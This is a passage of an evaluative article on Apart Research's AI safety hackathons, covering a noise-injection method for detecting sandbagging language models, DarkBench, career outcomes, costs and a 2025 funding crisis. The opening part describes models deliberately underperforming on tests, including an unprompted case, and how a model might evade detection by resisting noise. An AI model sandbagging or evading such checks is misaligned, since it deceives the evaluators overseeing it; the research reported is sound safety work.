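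During the weekend, the team saw the expected rise in two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Phi 3 small. It later reported that the method also worked on models trained to underperform, not just those instructed to. But the noise did not fully restore a model's performance, so the team was developing the method as a warning sign instead of a way to measure hidden ability.

A reader asked what would happen if a model's training had made it resistant to noise. The team's separate update on the method implies that resistance alone would not be enough to escape detection. The sandbagging would have to withstand noise better than the model's general abilities do, and the model would have to influence its own training to make that happen. These requirements make evasion harder but don't rule it out. The method also needs access to the weights, which outside testers of commercial models often lack.

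The first paper followed within about six months. Tice, Kreer and colleagues presented the method in *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment* at a workshop of NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference. Three more authors had joined by then, including Teun van der Weij and Felix Hofstätter, who had already published on sandbagging.

The full paper took another year. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested models of various designs and sizes and published the results in the main track of NeurIPS 2025. In the most important new result, Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, underperformed in one setting without being told to, and adding noise brought out its full performance. This went well beyond the weekend project, because the earlier method could not recover full performance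 and because a model that is really sandbagging will not have been told to by the tester. Tice and colleagues call the pattern a "reliable, model-agnostic signal", which is a strong claim to make about untested models.

*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* reports a further, smaller test on 350 school maths questions, using Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model about eighty times smaller than Mistral Large. The title is also the conclusion, though the author was not completely certain that the code scaled the noise as intended.

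All five members of the weekend team are among the 2025 paper's ten authors, so the research clearly started at the hackathon. But the project took about 18 months to reach the main conference, compared with the four to eight months Apart gives for getting from a sprint to the end of the Fellowship. The project is good evidence that a weekend idea can become a strong paper, but it provides little evidence about whether the Studio helps, since it started before the Studio existed.

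### Which papers began at a hackathon?

The origins of Apart's other well-known papers are less clear. DarkBench is a benchmark that tests chatbots for "dark patterns", behaviour that manipulates users, such as flattery or favouring the developer's own products. ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper for an oral presentation in 2025, which Apart Research says only the top 1.8 percent of accepted papers received. The work also led to Kran being invited to advise the EU AI Office on testing for manipulation.

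DarkBench may have started at a hackathon. Akash Kundu, one of its first authors, was on a team that received an honourable mention at the June 2024 deception event for a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf. But Kran was also an author, and Apart lists the paper among its own key results without explaining how it began. It is also unclear whether 3CB, a 2024 benchmark of how well AI agents carry out cyberattacks, began at a hackathon. Kran co-wrote that paper too. Apart's critique of Meta's cybersecurity tests looks more like staff research, since Apart says it established the expertise of its "Core team".

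Apart doesn't separate these origins in its totals either. In November 2025, it counted 22 peer-reviewed publications by its 105 fellows. By October 2026, it was reporting "60+" publications in AI safety. The figures are compatible because the later one covers almost another year and the whole organisation, including a research division with its own staff. It may also include preprints and reports, since Apart doesn't describe all of those publications as peer-reviewed. This broader definition probably accounts for most of the increase, because such a small organisation is unlikely to have roughly tripled its peer-reviewed papers in eleven months.

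Even if each of the 22 papers came from a different weekend project, fewer than 5 percent of the 485 reports submitted by then had led to a peer-reviewed publication through Apart. The share is probably lower, because some fellows joined projects that didn't start at a hackathon. But the share of reports that eventually become papers could be higher, because recent ones had had little time to be published and some teams may have published without Apart's help.

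## Do the hackathons bring people into AI safety work, and are they worth the cost?

Apart aims the hackathons mainly at people who already have a technical career. Unlike many fellowships, a weekend event doesn't require them to move to another city or leave a job. Apart then chooses whom to support further based on their work. Jaime Raldúa (2025), in *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent development*, calls this a funnel "with a wide entry and a narrow exit". Raldúa considers it an advantage that most people leave after a sprint or the Studio, because staff can then concentrate on the most promising participants.

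The reasoning is plausible, but a hackathon could be very good at finding talented people and still achieve little if those people were already going to enter the field.

### The 2023 survey

Apart Research wrote in its 2023 grant application, citing survey results, that participants had reported a 9.15 percent increase in their probability of an AI safety career and that the hackathons had an "8.7/10 net promoter score".

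Apart's net promoter score of 8.7 out of ten is probably the average answer to a question asking how likely people are, from 0 to 10, to recommend something. That average is good, but it is less informative than a net promoter score, which is normally the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below, and runs from −100 to 100. An average of 8.7 could go with a score of 70, if 70 of 100 people answer 9 and the rest answer 8, or a score of 35, if 35 answer 10 and the rest answer 8.

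The career figure is ambiguous too. The 9.15 percent rise could be in percentage points, which would take someone from 40 percent to about 49, or relative, which would take them to about 44. Apart didn't report how many people responded or how long after the event they were surveyed. People who have just finished an exciting weekend may overestimate how much it will change their plans.

Later numbers suggest they did. If the figure meant percentage points and held for all 900 participants Apart had counted by then, the hackathons would already have led to about 82 additional AI safety careers. More than two years later, when the hackathons had had over 5,000 participants, Apart counted 30 placements. That gap is large, even allowing for the time careers take and the placements Apart misses.

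### People who changed careers

Individual cases are better evidence, because readers can check whether someone did the work and got the job. Sami Jawhar's is probably the clearest. In its mid-2025 appeal, Apart Research described a serial entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics, evidently Jawhar, who took part in the March 2024 hackathon with METR and then joined METR's technical staff "largely because of our event". This is easy to believe, because METR needed people who could write tasks, but it is Apart's explanation of why METR hired him.

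Cameron Tice, from the team that worked on sandbagging, founded Geodesic Research, which studies the safety of the reasoning that models write out before they answer. According to Apart, Tice said his life changed the moment he applied for a hackathon, and the papers that followed support at least part of this claim.

Philip Quirke made the biggest change of field. A testimonial in Apart Research's *From Idea to Impact*, apparently by Quirke, describes going from IT professional "with zero AI experience" to research lead at an AI safety company in less than two years. In its November 2025 appeal, Apart Research named the company as Martian and also listed a post at the research organisation FAR.AI, five papers and $90,000 in grants.

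Luke Marks, now a research fellow at Anthropic, is the only one of the four to have estimated Apart's effect, putting it at "1.5–2 years of counterfactual career progress". On that estimate, Marks would probably have entered the field anyway, but later. Marks was describing the Fellowship, which lasts months, so the estimate is weak evidence about the effect of a weekend hackathon.

A few participants' careers can be traced without testimonials. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier entered the second hackathon and later co-directed Apart. Clement Neo, who helped find the "an" neuron in GPT-2, was a research engineer at Singapore's AI safety institute by mid-2025 and also worked part-time for Apart. Renan Araujo, who ran a hackathon in Brazil, reported that a former member of his talent programme led a team, won an honorary prize and used the project to get into a fellowship at CHERI, a Swiss programme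 on existential risk. This is useful evidence because it comes from someone outside Apart and the participant had stopped working on AI governance.

None of these cases can show how many people would have entered the field without Apart. Someone who spends a weekend on AI safety is already unusually interested in it, and someone who wins a prize is probably able enough to enter the field another way. People who tried a hackathon and lost interest rarely write testimonials. Apart also has a reason to collect success stories, because they help it raise money. In *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, a 2025 forum thread, Kran wrote that Apart had been surprised by how important anecdotes were to its fundraising and had put too few in its applications. By then its donation page had 36 testimonials.

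### Thirty placements among 5,000 participants

Apart counted 26 placements in mid-2025 and 30 by November, at more than 20 organisations. Thirty out of 5,000 participants is 0.6 percent. This ratio is hard to interpret because both numbers are uncertain.

Some errors make this rate too low. The 5,000 probably includes no-shows and may count some people more than once, so fewer people had a chance to benefit. If 2,500 people did a project, the rate would be 1.2 percent. Recent participants have also had little time to change jobs, and Apart has missed some participants who did. In November 2025, it wrote that it had "tracked limited data" on people at local sites, and that organisers in Paris, at Georgia Tech and elsewhere had reported multiple career changes.

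Other errors make the ratio overstate the hackathons' effect. Some of the 30 jobs may have gone to fellows who joined Apart without attending a hackathon. The definition of a placement also seems broad. Kran's list of employers in the 2025 thread included the security company HiddenLayer and an organisation called AIforAnimals, as well as METR, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Kran listed places on training programmes separately, so those don't seem to inflate the total.

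The Fellowship may account for many of the placements. If all 30 went to former fellows, 29 percent of Apart's 105 fellows would have found such a job. That would be a respectable rate for a part-time programme, but Apart chooses its fellows for their ability, and many might have done well elsewhere.

Better tracking would help show whether the hackathons bring people into AI safety work. One of the donors in 2023, Yashvardhan Sharma, asked Apart to follow participants' careers and record new jobs and promotions. Kran replied that Apart hadn't had the capacity to track everyone and that its data were "not comprehensive". Two years later, Apart wrote that it was working on the problem. The sign-up form for its November 2026 hackathon asks for a LinkedIn profile and, optionally, for people's current job and whether they are open to new roles. Apart could use those answers to look people up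 a year later.

Apart could also test whether its further support helps people find safety jobs by comparing teams just above and just below the cut-off for it. These teams should be about equally good, so if members of the teams just above it later found many more safety jobs, the support would be the likely reason. The effect of the hackathon itself is harder to measure, because almost anyone who wants to take part can do so online.

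### What a hackathon costs

In November 2025, Apart told donors that about $12,500 would pay for a hackathon for more than 300 people, which is at most $42 each. A place in the Studio cost about $1,000 and a place in the Fellowship about $5,000. Other figures for the price of a hackathon vary a lot:

| Source of the figure | Amount | Hackathons | Amount per hackathon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, two grants | $130,050 | 4 | about $32,500 |
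| Apart, 2023 grant application | $50,000 | 5 | $10,000 |
| Apart, mid-2025 appeal | $50,000 | 3 | about $16,700 |
| Apart, November 2025 appeal | $12,500 | 1 | $12,500 |

These are sums that Apart asked for or received, so they may not cover the full cost. The 2023 budget, for example, paid for one new manager but left out the existing staff who would also work on the events. Sponsors and local hosts contribute too. The Bogotá hub alone cost over a quarter of the $12,500, even with an unpaid organiser.

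The cost per participant also depends on who counts as a participant. If sign-ups led to reports at the same rate as in the September 2026 sprint, which Schipper judged, 300 sign-ups would produce about 72 reports, at about $170 per report. That is still cheap for a weekend of research by a small team, if the research is any good.

Apart's prices for fellows and papers are more consistent with each other. In mid-2025 it asked for $100,000 to produce four peer-reviewed papers, or $25,000 each. Its 105 fellows had produced 22 papers, almost five fellows per paper. Five fellows at $5,000 each also cost $25,000.

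The cost per placement is a better measure of whether Apart brings people into the field than any of these prices. The 26 placements by mid-2025 came over about two and a half years, or about ten a year, and Apart had raised about $680,000 in the previous 12 months. That works out to about $68,000 per placement, or twice that if half of those people would have found similar jobs anyway. This is a rough estimate, because Apart's budget was smaller in earlier years and the same money also paid for research. A price of $68,000 could be reasonable for an additional safety researcher, though it is much less impressive than the $42 figure.

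### The 2025 funding crisis

Apart Research (2025) named the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Open Philanthropy as the sources of that $680,000. By the spring of 2025, Apart was close to running out of money. It warned that its funding would expire in June and asked the public for $954,800, enough to employ the equivalent of eight full-time staff for a year, with salaries making up 73 percent of the budget. Apart could continue its research and events for three months with $238,700, but with only $120,000 it would have to cut staff and all its programmes.

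The campaign started slowly. An early version of its page on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, shows ten donors offering a total of $346. One person, who had previously given about $300 after taking part in a hackathon, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether a major funder had withdrawn, whether Apart had hired too quickly, and why it had no reserve.

Kran answered that the immediate cause was a refusal by the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on AI risk. Apart had been confident of getting the money because it had done better than promised with its previous grant. Kran said the person who handled Apart's application had rated it second-highest, but the fund was short of money and the request was too large. Slow replies from funders then left little time for a public campaign. Kran denied another reader's suggestion that Open Philanthropy had pulled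 out. Open Philanthropy had made several smaller grants, which Kran called pivotal, but had not paid for Apart's growth.

Kran also listed what Apart could have done differently. The most important mistake was probably planning its growth on the assumption that funding would continue its 2022 to 2024 trend. Kran thought it might have been better for Apart to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer. Apart should also have followed its funders' own finances more closely, met the funders more often in San Francisco and London, and looked earlier for donors outside AI safety. Kran still concluded that the team had "acted as well as we could", which is hard to reconcile with this list.

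Kran also argued that people in AI safety read too much into a funder's refusal, since many early investors turned down Airbnb and Amazon. But these companies are famous because they succeeded, so they don't show how often rejected proposals turn out to be good. Kran's more convincing explanation is that funders readily pay for specific research projects, while only a few pay for general field-building. This may be one reason Apart now puts its own research first.

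Apart survived, though it's unclear how much the campaign raised. In a comment thanking a supporter afterwards, Apart announced a reorganisation, more frequent sprints and quarterly research workshops. It ran five hackathons between June and November, but in November it had only about four full-time staff, half the number in the campaign budget.

### Criticisms and replies

There doesn't seem to be an independent study of Apart's results. The closest thing is a short assessment in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, a guide for donors by Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The guide lists Apart with "low" confidence, which is still praise because it leaves out most organisations. Mowshowitz trusted Apart to run hackathons well but doubted that AI safety benefits from them, and wondered whether they just "flood the zone with more variations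 on the same ideas". This is an informed opinion rather than an evaluation, because Mowshowitz had little time to assess each organisation and had chosen to give talent programmes low priority.

The worry about repetition seems justified for large events. When more than 200 teams work on the same few tracks over one weekend, many will have similar ideas and little time to check what others have already done. Repetition matters less if the main purpose is to find people, since two teams with the same idea can still show how well they carry it out.

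The same distinction helps in judging the complaint that hackathon projects are soon abandoned. Participants could instead spend the weekend improving open-source software that researchers already use, as programmers do at the sprints attached to Python conferences. Their work would be more likely to last, and they would practise software engineering, which AI safety needs. This is a good alternative for engineers, but Apart would learn less about whether someone can choose a research question and test it, which is what it wants to know when it selects fellows.

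Araujo had doubts about the quality of the research and the emphasis on publishing it. Kran replied that judges had generally been "pleasantly surprised" by what teams managed in the time, and that working towards a publication gives newcomers a deadline, outside reviewers, and code and talks they can show to others. Araujo had already conceded some of this, and gave $5,000 in the belief that the hackathons' main value was finding talent. Araujo seems to be right about both the research and the talent, since a weak report can still be a useful first attempt if the team goes on to do better work.

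Kran wrote that most participants were graduate students or further on, with about 30 to 40 percent in the middle of a technical career, and that people who saw Apart as a pipeline for undergraduates had misunderstood it. Kran gave the figures from memory and offered to check them. They describe who takes part, but it would be more useful to know who later gets a job. Jawhar and Quirke were both experienced professionals, but Apart has not published a breakdown of all 30 placements.

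It is less clear whether the field needs more newcomers at all. Mowshowitz asked why donors should pay for more "talent funnels" when so many good organisations lack money, and worried that some of the people these programmes train will end up making AI more capable at the large companies. Apart's list of employers includes Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but Kran didn't say which teams people had joined.

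Apart's finances strengthen the first part of this objection. In November 2025 it wrote that it could not support all its qualified applicants without more money. Another hackathon would then mostly add to the number of people waiting for support, while the same $12,500 would pay for two or three fellows. Hackathons can still be worth running when a partner is looking for staff, as METR was, or wants to interest people in a new subject. Tyler Tracy of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said in a testimonial that he was "still reaping the benefit" of a hackathon that had created interest in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy.

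For everyone else, much of the follow-up depends on local organisers, many of them unpaid. They can introduce participants to each other and keep them involved between events, as Araujo's programme did in Brazil. Apart replies that its later programmes are remote, so a good team can continue from anywhere. That helps the few teams it selects, but other participants in cities without an active group may have nothing to attend after the hackathon.
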